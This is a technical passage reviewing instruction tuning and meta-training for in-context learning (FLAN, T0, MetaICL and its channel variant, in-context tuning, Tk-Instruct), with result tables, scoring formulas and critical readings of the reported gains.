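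Webson and colleagues wanted T0 to handle whatever phrasing a user chose, so they tested whether training on more varied prompts would help. They compared T5 without tuning, a model tuned with one prompt per dataset, one tuned with an average of 5.7, and the full T0 with 8.03, counting reversed tasks. All three tuned models trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the median accuracy on some of the held-out datasets.

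| Dataset | No tuning | 1 prompt | 5.7 prompts | 8.03 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| ANLI R1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| Winogrande | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| StoryCloze | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |

On most of these datasets, a single prompt produced more than half of the gain. Going from one prompt to 5.7 raised the median on eight of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on seven. Adding the reversed tasks again improved most of the medians and narrowed the spread on eight datasets. CB gained by far the most from variety, but its last increase, from 64.3 to 78.6, is a difference of eight items out of 56.

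Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from using more templates per dataset. They tuned models with one, four or ten templates per dataset and tested them on three held-out clusters. Extra templates made a negligible difference with one dataset in each training cluster, and no difference with four. The researchers had expected the variety to matter, and suggested that a model of FLAN's size may not easily overfit to a single task.

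Another explanation from Webson and colleagues is that their prompts differed more from one another than FLAN's did. One of their prompts for a paraphrase dataset is written as a message from an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether two posts can be merged. FLAN's templates are mostly one-sentence variations on the same question. If this explanation is right, counting templates is a poor way to measure variety. Neither team tested it directly, which they could have done by tuning the same model on both sets of prompts.

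For comparison, Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with the ten prompts they had used for T0. One of them, the prompt that GPT-3's developers had published, gave 58.8%, below the published 63.5%. The other nine gave a median of 52.96%, where guessing gives 50%. T0's median over all ten was 81.2%. The nine GPT-3 scores had a small interquartile range, 1.28 points, but only because nearly all of them were near chance.

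The result fits Wei and colleagues' finding with LaMDA-PT that a wording clear to a person may not work on a base model. Tuning made many more wordings usable, but performance still varied between them. FLAN's scores had a standard deviation across templates of 7.9 points on RTE and 14.7 on CB, so a user who tried only one reasonable instruction could still get poor results.

### When the task is already text continuation

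An item in the style of HellaSwag might give the text "She cracks two eggs into a bowl and picks up a whisk. She", followed by four possible endings. A base model can score each ending by its probability as the next piece of text, which pretraining taught it to estimate, so an instruction to choose the most likely ending adds nothing useful. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning doesn't help with tasks of this form.

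Their evidence was a group of seven commonsense and coreference datasets, most of which use unfinished sentences or passages. They counted an improvement over LaMDA-PT on only three. The averages in the appendix are slightly higher on four, but on two of those, COPA and PIQA (a test of practical know-how), the difference is 0.6 points. Scores fell from 57.0 to 56.4 on HellaSwag and from 68.3 to 67.3 on Winogrande.

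Performance fell much more on ReCoRD, a dataset outside that group. The task is to fill a gap in a sentence about a news story with the correct name, and Wei and colleagues class it as language modelling too. LaMDA-PT scored 87.8 and FLAN 67.8. Tuning can therefore damage an ability the base model had, at least when the prompt includes an instruction.

When Webson and colleagues removed the instruction and gave T0 only the text to continue, it scored 57.93% on HellaSwag, level with FLAN. Its median with the usual prompts was 33.65%, so the low score came largely from the prompts. On Winogrande the same change made little difference (62.15%, compared with a median of 60.46%), so redundant instructions can't fully explain why T0 trailed GPT-3 there. They also don't explain the results on StoryCloze, where both FLAN and T0 made large gains even though that task also involves choosing a continuation.

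T0 did even worse on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word. It got 18.7% right in the standard form and 27.8% in GPT-3's fill-in-the-blank form. A version of GPT-3 of about T0's size scored 72.5%. Webson and colleagues left LAMBADA out of their main results, partly because it differs so much from the other completion tasks and partly because GPT-3's pretraining data contained many of the test passages.

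FLAN also failed at some tasks that clearly need an instruction. Wei and colleagues report that it could not return the second word of a sentence, and that when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

### Were the held-out tasks really new?

Both teams checked whether test items had appeared in the pretraining text. Wei and colleagues flagged any item that shared a run of about 13 words with LaMDA-PT's data, then scored FLAN on only the unflagged items. On RTE, where they had flagged a third of the items, accuracy was 84.2% on the rest and 84.1% overall. Across all the datasets, they found that removing flagged items did not generally lower scores. Scores did drop by more than 1% on ReCoRD and PIQA, which are continuation tasks, where having seen the full sentence could help.

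The check is much weaker for ANLI R1, since only 14 of the 1,000 items were clean. But 97% of the overlaps were in the passages, which come from Wikipedia, and training on a passage doesn't show a model whether a newly written hypothesis follows from it.

Webson and colleagues found 5.2% of RTE's hypotheses in T5's pretraining text, mostly short factual statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". They also found matches for 9% of HellaSwag items. T0 scored 33.65% on HellaSwag, so those matches can't have helped much.

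Searches of this kind find copied items, but a model may also have been trained on the task itself during pretraining. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are effectively training data for question answering. They suspect that such pages explain much of what base models can do zero-shot. "Held out" in these experiments means absent from the tuning data, but the models had surely seen general-knowledge questions, for example, during pretraining.

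Even within the tuning data, which datasets count as the same task is partly a matter of opinion. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets before testing on entailment, but Webson and colleagues kept them, arguing that a paraphrase has to hold in both directions while entailment only has to hold in one. One of them went through ANLI and RTE by hand and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cited earlier work in which training on a paraphrase dataset first made a model worse at RTE. However, they held out sentence completion, partly because they thought it might be too close to entailment.

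They also had doubts about "commonsense" as a category, since datasets with that label range from physical intuition to American customs. They classified question-answering datasets mainly by format, such as multiple choice or copying an answer from a passage. Wei and colleagues' clusters depend more on content, which can separate similar datasets. They put OpenBookQA under reading comprehension and ARC under general-knowledge questions, although both consist of multiple-choice questions about school science. By their published rules, the model they tested on OpenBookQA had ARC in its tuning data. Its 36-point gain on OpenBookQA, the largest accuracy gain in the first table above, may be partly due to training on ARC.

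## MetaICL: training a model to learn from examples in its prompt

FLAN and T0 were trained to follow written descriptions of tasks. A base model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, but pretraining develops that ability only incidentally, for instance when a web page lists similar items. *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) trains this ability directly. Its training data contain no task descriptions, only groups of solved examples from the same dataset, and the model has to infer the task from them.

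### One training step

Each step of meta-training has three parts:

1. Pick one task at random from the training collection.
2. Draw k + 1 of its labelled examples, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁).
3. Join the first k examples and the last input into one sequence, and adjust the weights to raise

p_θ(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁)

Suppose that k = 2 and the program draws three rows from an entailment dataset. The sequence would look roughly like this:

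```
All the trains were late this morning. One train arrived on time this morning.
contradiction

Two men are carrying a sofa. The men are brothers.
neutral

Marta sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday. A neighbour bought a bicycle.
```

The target is "entailment", and only this last label counts towards the loss. The answers are the original dataset's label words. The next training step may use film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", so the model can't rely on one fixed list of answers.

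At test time, the user supplies k labelled examples of an unseen task and one unlabelled input in the same layout. The weights stay fixed, and the model chooses its answer by rank classification.

Leaving out descriptions avoided having to write a template for every dataset. In early trials, Min and colleagues also found that templates from previous work did not consistently help with few-shot prompts, even where they helped with zero-shot ones.

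### The channel variant

MetaICL's best results come from a variant that turns the question round. A direct model scores each label given the input, while a channel model scores the input given each label. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label is most probable. Min and colleagues also assume that all labels are equally likely beforehand, so p(y) is 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of labels. This is also constant, so the most probable label is the one with the highest p(x | y).

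To train a channel model, the researchers put each label before its input and move the target to the end:

```
contradiction
All the trains were late this morning. One train arrived on time this morning.

neutral
Two men are carrying a sofa. The men are brothers.

entailment
```

The target is now the pair of sentences about Marta. At test time, the program builds one such sequence for each possible label and compares the probabilities of the input:

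ŷ = the c in C with the highest p_θ(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, c)

Suppose the log-probability of the Marta sentences is −38.2 after "entailment", −39.0 after "neutral" and −41.5 after "contradiction" (invented figures). Under the uniform prior, the three labels then have probabilities of about 67%, 30% and 3%.

Base models tend to favour label words that are common or that appeared late in the prompt. A channel model scores each label by how probable the input is given that label, so the label's own probability isn't part of the score. Training also has many more target tokens per example, because the model learns to predict every word of the input. But the method needs a list of candidate answers and must score each one separately, so it can't write a summary or a translation.

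The channel form can help even without training. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, prompted an untuned GPT-2 Large with 16 demonstrations, varying the label wording and the choice of examples. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the direct model averaged 58.9%, with a worst run of 50.6%, about chance. The channel model averaged 85.0%, with a worst run of 83.1%. A direct model that corrected for how common each label was averaged 66.8%. But on DBPedia, which has 14 labels, the corrected direct model scored 71.1% and the channel model 58.5%.

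### What meta-training added

For the MetaICL experiments, Min and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large, a base model with 770 million weights, on 142 English datasets. They divided these into training and target tasks in seven ways, with 52 different target tasks in total. In the high-to-low-resource split, they trained the model on 61 datasets with at least 10,000 examples each and tested it on 26 smaller ones. In other splits, they held out a type of task, such as entailment or paraphrase.

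The researchers gave the model k = 16 demonstrations for each target task, drawn at random without balancing the labels. They repeated every test with five sets of demonstrations. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and macro-F1 on classification tasks. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' individual F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

The table shows results on the high-to-low-resource split. The "worst set" column gives the average of each task's lowest score over the five sets.

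| Method | Trained on other tasks | Target examples used | Average | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | none | 34.8 | – |
| In-context learning | no | 16 in the prompt | 38.2 | 35.3 |
| Channel in-context learning | no | 16 in the prompt | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Multitask training, zero-shot | yes | none | 35.6 | – |
| MetaICL | yes | 16 in the prompt | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| Channel MetaICL | yes | 16 in the prompt | 49.1 | 46.8 |
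| Fine-tuning | no | 16 for training | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| Fine-tuning after meta-training | yes | 16 for training | 52.0 | 47.9 |

Direct MetaICL beat ordinary in-context learning by five points. Channel scoring of the untuned model gained almost exactly as much, so a developer could have matched direct MetaICL's average without any training. Meta-training did make the results less dependent on the choice of demonstrations, and it added six points when combined with channel scoring.

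Multitask training without demonstrations barely improved on the untuned model, much like FLAN's training on bare inputs. This training also left out instructions, so its low score is weak evidence about instruction tuning. In a smaller experiment, Min and colleagues compared models with instructions and found that MetaICL improved further with both instructions and demonstrations.

Fine-tuning in this table means training on the 16 target examples, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned classifier would use thousands. Channel MetaICL scored 2.7 points higher than fine-tuning, with no training on the target task. Meta-training first and then fine-tuning on the 16 examples gave the highest score, 52.0.

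The other splits show how much depends on the channel form.

| Training tasks → target tasks | In-context | MetaICL | Channel in-context | Channel MetaICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large → small datasets | 38.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| Classification → classification | 37.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Other tasks → classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Question answering → question answering | 40.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
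| Other tasks → question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Other tasks → entailment | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Other tasks → paraphrase | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

Meta-training improved the channel model on all seven splits. Direct MetaICL beat the untuned channel model on only three, and on paraphrase it was no better than ordinary in-context learning. Its macro-F1 on paraphrase was 33.1, both on average and with the worst demonstrations. A model that gives the same answer to every item in a balanced two-label dataset scores 33.3, the average of 66.7 for the label it always picks and 0 for the other. Direct MetaICL may therefore have given the same answer to nearly every paraphrase item, whatever its prompt contained.

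The large gain on entailment calls for some caution, because Min and colleagues held out less related data than Wei and colleagues did. MetaICL's training tasks for that split included several paraphrase datasets, which FLAN's rule would have removed, and TabFact, where the model must decide whether a table supports a statement. The high-to-low-resource split is even looser because it separates datasets by size rather than type, so the model trained on two entailment datasets, MNLI and ANLI, before being tested on two others, RTE and CB.

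The researchers therefore also reported scores on target tasks from subject areas absent from training, such as finance, poetry and medicine. In the high-to-low-resource split, channel MetaICL scored 47.7 on those tasks and the untuned channel model scored 39.6, a slightly larger gap than on all the target tasks.

### A larger untuned model, and the limits

Meta-training took 4.5 hours on eight GPUs. An alternative is to use a larger model without tuning it, so Min and colleagues compared channel MetaICL with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, nearly eight times as many. On the high-to-low-resource split, MetaICL scored 49.1 and GPT-J, also using channel scoring, scored 48.6. MetaICL also scored higher on entailment, 54.6 to 47.2, and slightly higher on paraphrase.

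The researchers concluded that MetaICL matched or beat GPT-J, but this overstates its performance on question answering. When MetaICL had trained only on other kinds of task, GPT-J's channel score on question answering was about five points higher. GPT-J scored even higher, 50.8, with ordinary direct scoring.

The MetaICL paper lists several limits of the method. Demonstrations make every input longer, in both training and use, and MetaICL's sequences were about four times as long as those of the multitask model. Using more than 16 demonstrations helped little, probably because GPT-2 can take only 1,024 tokens. The experiments covered one fairly small type of model, and only tasks with a list of possible answers. Results also varied with the number and choice of training tasks.

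### In-context tuning: the same idea with instructions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, developed nearly the same method at the same time, but kept the task descriptions. For each training task, their in-context tuning lowers

−log p_θ(y | I, D, x)

with both an instruction I and a set of demonstrations D in the input. They drew new instructions and demonstrations at random for each target example, so the model practised with many combinations.

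The researchers tested it on two collections. In LAMA, the model must supply a fact, such as the object of a given relation, by choosing from about 21,000 words. BinaryClfs has 204 yes/no classification tasks. The researchers used 73 of these for testing and kept similar tasks out of the training set. They scored BinaryClfs with AUC-ROC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

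Each method in the table had five examples of the new task, except instruction tuning alone, which had none. MAML, an older method, trains starting weights that should work well on a new task after a few more training steps.

| Method | How it uses the five examples | LAMA, BERT-Large | BinaryClfs, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | in the prompt | 18.6 | 58.3 |
| Instruction tuning | does not use them | 18.0 | 66.3 |
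| MAML | changes the weights | 21.4 | 63.9 |
| Instruction tuning, then fine-tuning | changes the weights | 23.9 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning | in the prompt | 24.3 | 69.8 |

On BinaryClfs, instruction tuning alone produced most of the gain over the untuned model, and demonstrations added 3.5 points. On LAMA, instruction tuning alone did no better than demonstrations alone, but combining them scored about six points higher than either.

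In-context tuning also made the model less sensitive to the order and choice of demonstrations and to the wording of instructions. For GPT-2 Large on BinaryClfs, the variance due to demonstration order fell from 8.84 to 1.58, and the variance due to demonstration choice fell from 20.33 to 11.62. The reduction for instruction wording, measured on LAMA, was smaller, averaging 19%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model became less sensitive because it was trained on so many orders and selections of demonstrations.

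Chen and colleagues found that in-context tuning matched or slightly beat training on the new examples, whereas in MetaICL's tests, fine-tuning after meta-training beat channel MetaICL by three points. They think the number of examples may explain the difference. They used at most five, and the 16 in MetaICL's tests give weight-updating methods more data to learn from.

### From 16 demonstrations to over a thousand

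Current models accept far longer inputs than GPT-2. He, Peng and colleagues (2025) extended MetaICL in *You Only Fine-tune Once* to prompts with between 20 and about 1,500 demonstrations, depending on the length of the demonstrations. They used Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion weights and a context window of 32,000 tokens.

Computing the loss on only the last of several hundred answers would waste most of each sequence. He and colleagues count every answer:

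L(θ) = −Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, n

The model predicts the first answer with no demonstrations, the sixth after five and the hundredth after 99, so one sequence trains it on prompts of every length. The researchers estimate that using a loss on the last answer alone would have taken 237 billion training tokens, instead of 2.2 billion, to cover the same range.

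The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out datasets, using the number of demonstrations that worked best for that model. In Clinc and Banking77, the model has to recognise what a customer wants, choosing from 151 and 77 options respectively.

| Mistral 7B | Clinc | Banking77 | Entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 90.8 | 55.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| Tuned without demonstrations | 88.6 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
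| Tuned with 5 demonstrations | 96.1 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 82.2 |
| Tuned with many demonstrations | 97.5 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuned on each target task | 97.8 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 |

A single model with long prompts came within 1.4 points of separate fine-tuned models on all four. Tuning with five demonstrations already gave it most of its advantage over the untuned model. On Clinc, the many-shot version needed more than 1,200 demonstrations to approach the fine-tuned model, so a user still has to collect labelled data.

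He and colleagues then removed every training dataset of the same type as the test task. Accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.0% on Banking77 and from 85.9% to 84.4% on entailment. But with fewer than 200 demonstrations, the model without classification training did worse on Banking77 than the untuned model, so training on other tasks helped only when prompts were very long.

In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved further from natural language tasks by training an instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 3 million artificial prediction problems. Each problem was a table of numbers and categories with a hidden rule linking the columns to a label, and the model was trained to predict labels for new rows from up to 1,024 solved ones. The prompts left out column names and any description of the data, so the model had to find the rule in the examples. On real tables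 from fields such as finance and biology, its accuracy rose steadily as the number of demonstrations grew from 8 to 1,024. With up to 512, it stayed within about 2% of the accuracy of a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on each table separately. The model also kept its general knowledge, scoring 75.4% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

Other researchers train models to learn from their own earlier moves instead of solved examples. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a model plays repeated rounds of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, and reinforcement learning rewards its total score over all the rounds. The model is then tested on different games, including Mastermind and mazes, which it has to learn from its earlier moves in the prompt.

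### What the model learns to do with its demonstrations

A model can lower the meta-training loss without fully using its demonstrations. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) observed this in a two-layer transformer. They gave it four labelled items and asked it to label a fifth. Each of three possible tasks assigned the labels differently, so the right answer depended on which task the examples came from.

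Training went through three stages. At first the network did not use the examples and got 30–40% right, about the same as guessing among three tasks. It then began to use the labels in the prompt but not the items they belonged to, and accuracy rose to about 75%. A list of labels can help because, if no two items share a label, any label attached to another item can't be the answer. The network connected each item with its label only in the last stage, when accuracy reached 100%.

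Meta-training on real datasets leaves another shortcut, since a label such as "entailment" reveals the task. Symbol tuning, which *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes alongside MetaICL, removes this shortcut by replacing label words with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar".

The choice of demonstrations also matters. MetaICL draws them at random, so they rarely resemble the final input closely. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by tuning four models on translation, database queries and semantic parsing. After training with random demonstrations, the models translated about equally well whether the prompt contained unrelated sentences or a sentence very similar to the input, along with its correct translation. When given the similar sentence, they did worse than models tuned without demonstrations.

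Models trained only on the most similar examples used a close match well, but they did worse without one and were somewhat more likely to copy irrelevant answers. Malu and colleagues got good results across the whole range of similarity by mixing random sets, similar sets, and sets with one similar example among random ones. They tuned on one task at a time, which lets a model learn the task in its weights and ignore the demonstrations more easily than it could with MetaICL's mixture of tasks. Random selection may therefore do less harm in MetaICL.

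Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, found that the ability to use a prompt can be quite specific. Their test defines endings for made-up words, such as "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many. The prompt gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must write the form for many big wugs. The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied form, eight preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Models learned to produce the correct form after further training on artificial documents that defined endings and then required them. Training on exercises made from definitions in real documents helped when a prompt gave labels new meanings, but did not help with the made-up words.

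### Tuning the context instead of the weights

The methods described so far train the model's weights beforehand and don't change them for a new task. Test-time training, a more recent method, applies almost the same objective to the new task's demonstrations. It hides each answer in turn and trains the model to predict it from the other examples.

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the model's weights fixed. When a transformer processes a prompt, each layer stores vectors, called keys and values, that later tokens draw on. Context Tuning starts from the vectors for the demonstrations and adjusts them by gradient descent until they lead to the right answers, so they no longer correspond to any text. While training on one demonstration, it masks that demonstration's own vectors, because the model could otherwise copy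 the answer.

Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 on MetaICL's high-to-low-resource split, again with 16 demonstrations. Ordinary in-context learning scored 35.6, test-time training 44.1, and Context Tuning 44.2. Context Tuning took 145 seconds per task, compared with 342 for test-time training. Combining Context Tuning with test-time training raised the score to 47.6. Lu and colleagues point out that Context Tuning alone beats the 43.3 that Min and colleagues reported for MetaICL, but that score is for the direct model. Channel MetaICL scored 49.1, higher than any of these results.

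The method also helps newer models. It raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 63.1% to 69.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Qwen3-32B received no MetaICL-style meta-training for this test, and the improvement came entirely from optimising its representation of the demonstrations.

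## Training on task descriptions and examples together

The main versions of FLAN and T0 learned from task descriptions alone, and MetaICL learned from examples alone. Chen and colleagues found that combining the two beat using either alone on LAMA, which suggests that descriptions and examples do not carry the same information. Researchers have since used the combination for specialised work, such as recognising emotions in conversation (*In-Context Examples Matter*, 2025). Super-NaturalInstructions allows a more detailed test, because each of its tasks has both a definition and examples.

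### Tk-Instruct on 119 unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues reserved 12 task types for testing, including entailment and coreference. They also dropped any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. This left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing, with up to 100 items from each test task.

Tk-Instruct had to write out its answers, whereas FLAN and T0 could pick from a list in classification tasks. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, then

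P = L / (words in the output), R = L / (words in the reference), ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "A neighbour bought a bicycle" and the model writes "A neighbour bought her old bicycle". Four words match in order, so precision is 4/6, recall is 4/5 and the ROUGE-L score is 73 out of 100. "A neighbour sold a bicycle" also matches four words and scores 80, although it means the opposite. One-word labels avoid this problem because each answer scores either 100 or 0, so the average is the accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L rankings of models almost exactly matched those of human raters, but they warn that a model can score well on tasks such as grammar correction by copying the input.

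Every model in the table received the same prompts, with a definition and two correct examples.

| Model | Weights | Earlier tuning | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a random example | – | – | 28.5 |
| T5-LM | 11 billion | none | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | short prompts | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | none | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | instructions and human preferences | 52.1 |
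| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 757 tasks, definition and two examples | 62.0 |
| T5 with supervised training | 11 billion | 1,000 labelled items from each test task | 74.3 |

Tuning T5-LM to make T0 had produced large gains on T0's own test prompts, but it added only two points here. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differ too much in style from T0's. T0's tuning prompts also contained no examples, so the long definitions, the examples or both could explain its low score.

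Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by almost ten points with a sixteenth of the weights. It had an advantage because it was trained on exactly the layout used in the test, but InstructGPT's training data, which OpenAI had not released, may have included some of the test tasks. The GPT-3 and InstructGPT scores are also less precise, because the researchers could afford to test those models on only 20 items per task.

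### Changing the format after training

Wang and colleagues tuned separate models on different prompt formats and tested each model on every format to see which parts of the prompt mattered. They used a version of T5 with 3 billion weights, so the scores aren't comparable with the 62.0 above.

| Format in tuning | Tested on definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset tag | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
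| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The first two test columns differ too much for tuning to have taught the models a general skill of working out the task from whatever the prompt contained. The model tuned on examples scored 49.3 when tested with examples but only 22.4 with definitions. Even the model tuned on dataset tags scored higher than that with definitions, though it hadn't been trained on them either.

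Despite the low score, the example-tuned model seems to have been able to make some use of a definition. Its score rose from 49.3 to 52.3 when the prompt had both a definition and examples. The examples probably showed it what kind of output to write, and the definition could then help. The definition-tuned model gained just 1.4 points from two added examples, so it seems to have made little use of them.

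Training on both task definitions and examples gave the best score, 54.3. When given only one of the two, the combined model scored only slightly lower than the specialised models, by 2.9 points with definitions and 0.3 with examples. Adding two negative examples left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6.

Later work on the internals of language models also suggests that task descriptions and examples work partly through different mechanisms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. They recorded each head's average output while a model did a task correctly. Then they inserted that output into a run with an uninformative prompt, such as examples with shuffled labels,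 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

For each model, the researchers compared the 20 most useful heads under demonstrations with the 20 most useful under instructions. The two lists shared only seven heads in the 3-billion-weight Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-weight ones. Adding the combined outputs of both sets usually raised accuracy more than adding the output of one set. For some models, though, adding the same set's output twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger signal rather than different information.

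### How many examples a description is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure a description by the number of demonstrations that could replace it. Suppose a model makes a certain error with n demonstrations and the description, and would need n* demonstrations to do equally well without it. The description's effective sample size is

ESSₙ = n* − n

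The Tk-Instruct results give a rough example, with ROUGE-L in place of error. The model tuned on a definition and two examples scored 42.1 when given only a definition and 44.5 when given only one example, so a definition alone helped slightly less than one example. The model scored 52.4 with a definition and one example, and 50.3 with four examples and no definition, so adding a definition to one example helped more than adding three more examples.

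Nguyen and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple prediction problem. The task is a list of d unknown numbers, and each demonstration reveals a noisy weighted sum of them. A description gives an estimate of every number, with precision c (one divided by the variance of its error). An ideal predictor that has only the description makes an expected squared error of d/c. With t demonstrations and no description, if it knows almost nothing beforehand, the error is d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

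t = c + d + 1

With five numbers and a precision of 100, the description is worth 106 demonstrations. After the predictor has received 100 demonstrations, the description is still worth 103.

By contrast, a description that covers three of the five numbers is worth 3.2 demonstrations at first and 44.0 after 100 demonstrations, because the demonstrations fill in what it leaves out. Real task definitions are often incomplete in the same way. For example, a definition of entailment may explain the judgement well without showing how to word the answer.

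A description's value also rises with more demonstrations if the description might belong to another task. With a 10% chance of this, a description of all five numbers is initially worth only 4.7 demonstrations, however precise it is, because the predictor can't yet check whether it fits the task. After 100 demonstrations, it is worth 83.5.

Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on such problems and found that the networks learned from their training data how much weight to give descriptions. Networks trained with 10% irrelevant descriptions still gave descriptions too little weight when every test description was relevant, and gained only 60% of the possible benefit from them. Pretrained language models underused very precise descriptions when they answered without reasoning, but with reasoning enabled, most came close to the ideal predictor's error.

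### FLAN with demonstrations

Wei and colleagues also tuned and tested FLAN with up to 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Their prompts repeat the instruction with every demonstration, whereas Tk-Instruct's give the task definition once. They kept the same held-out clusters, so FLAN saw demonstrations of a test task only at test time.

In every cluster, average scores rose and the spread across templates fell. The table shows scores for some individual datasets. The FLAN scores are averages over templates, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

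| Dataset | Task | LaMDA-PT few-shot | FLAN zero-shot | FLAN few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | entailment | 34.4 | 64.1 ± 14.7 | 82.6 ± 4.4 |
| SNLI | entailment | 54.7 | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 62.3 ± 2.4 |
| ANLI R1 | entailment | 39.0 | 47.7 ± 1.4 | 44.2 ± 2.3 |
| Natural Questions | factual questions | 22.1 | 18.6 ± 2.7 | 27.2 ± 0.5 |
| WMT'14 | French to English | 34.7 | 35.5 ± 1.3 | 38.0 ± 0.1 |
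| WebNLG | turning structured facts into text | 56.5 | 43.4 ± 4.5 | 58.8 ± 1.1 |

(The WebNLG scores are ROUGE-L, and the translation scores are BLEU.)

On WebNLG, the untuned LaMDA-PT with three demonstrations beat FLAN with instructions alone by 13 points. Wei and colleagues found that demonstrations helped most on tasks with long or complex outputs, such as WebNLG, and suggested that the demonstrations show the model what the output should look like. The large drop in spread on CB also means that users' results depend less on finding a good wording.

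The cluster averages don't show that FLAN did worse with demonstrations on some datasets. Its scores fell on all three parts of ANLI, on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC (from 74.5 to 69.2) and on COPA (from 90.6 to 88.5). Long passages left room for only six demonstrations on ANLI and one on MultiRC, which may have made them less useful. But that can't explain the drop on COPA, where the prompt held 16.

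### MetaICL with instructions

Min and colleagues added P3's instructions to MetaICL's prompts for the 32 training tasks and 12 test tasks that had them. The tuned models in the table's last column had an average of 8.3 instructions per training task. All the few-shot rows use 16 demonstrations.

| Method | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 Large, zero-shot | 33.3 | 34.2 |
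| Untuned GPT-2 Large, few-shot | 34.5 | 45.2 |
| Untuned GPT-2 Large, channel few-shot | 39.0 | 39.6 |
| Multitask training, zero-shot | 35.7 | 37.1 |
| MetaICL | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Channel MetaICL | 42.2 | 46.9 |

Both MetaICL and its channel form improved with instructions. Varied instructions seem to have helped, since with only one per training task MetaICL scored 42.6 and its channel form 45.3. MetaICL without instructions scored 40.4, compared with 37.1 for multitask training with them, so for this small model 16 examples were more useful than a description.

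However, the untuned model with instructions and demonstrations scored 45.2, two points more than direct MetaICL. Its average with the least favourable demonstrations was also higher, 42.3 to 41.0. Only the channel form of MetaICL with instructions outperforms all the baselines, leading by 1.7 points, although Min and colleagues write that MetaICL with instructions does so in general.

P3's templates may have helped because they turn a bare dataset row into ordinary English, which is closer to GPT-2's pretraining text. Yet the same instructions added less than one point to the untuned model's zero-shot and channel scores, so a gain of almost 11 points in the remaining case is surprising. With only 12 test tasks and one chosen instruction for each, a few lucky wordings could have had a large effect. If the result is reliable, a developer using direct scoring could have skipped meta-training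 on these tasks and written better prompts instead.

On the same tasks, instructions added 4.7 points to Channel MetaICL's score. But Min and colleagues also use their results to argue against writing instructions, because the model scored 49.1 without them after training on all 61 tasks and 46.9 with them after training on fewer. The first score is an average over 26 test tasks and the second over 12, so the difference doesn't show that extra tasks help more than instructions.

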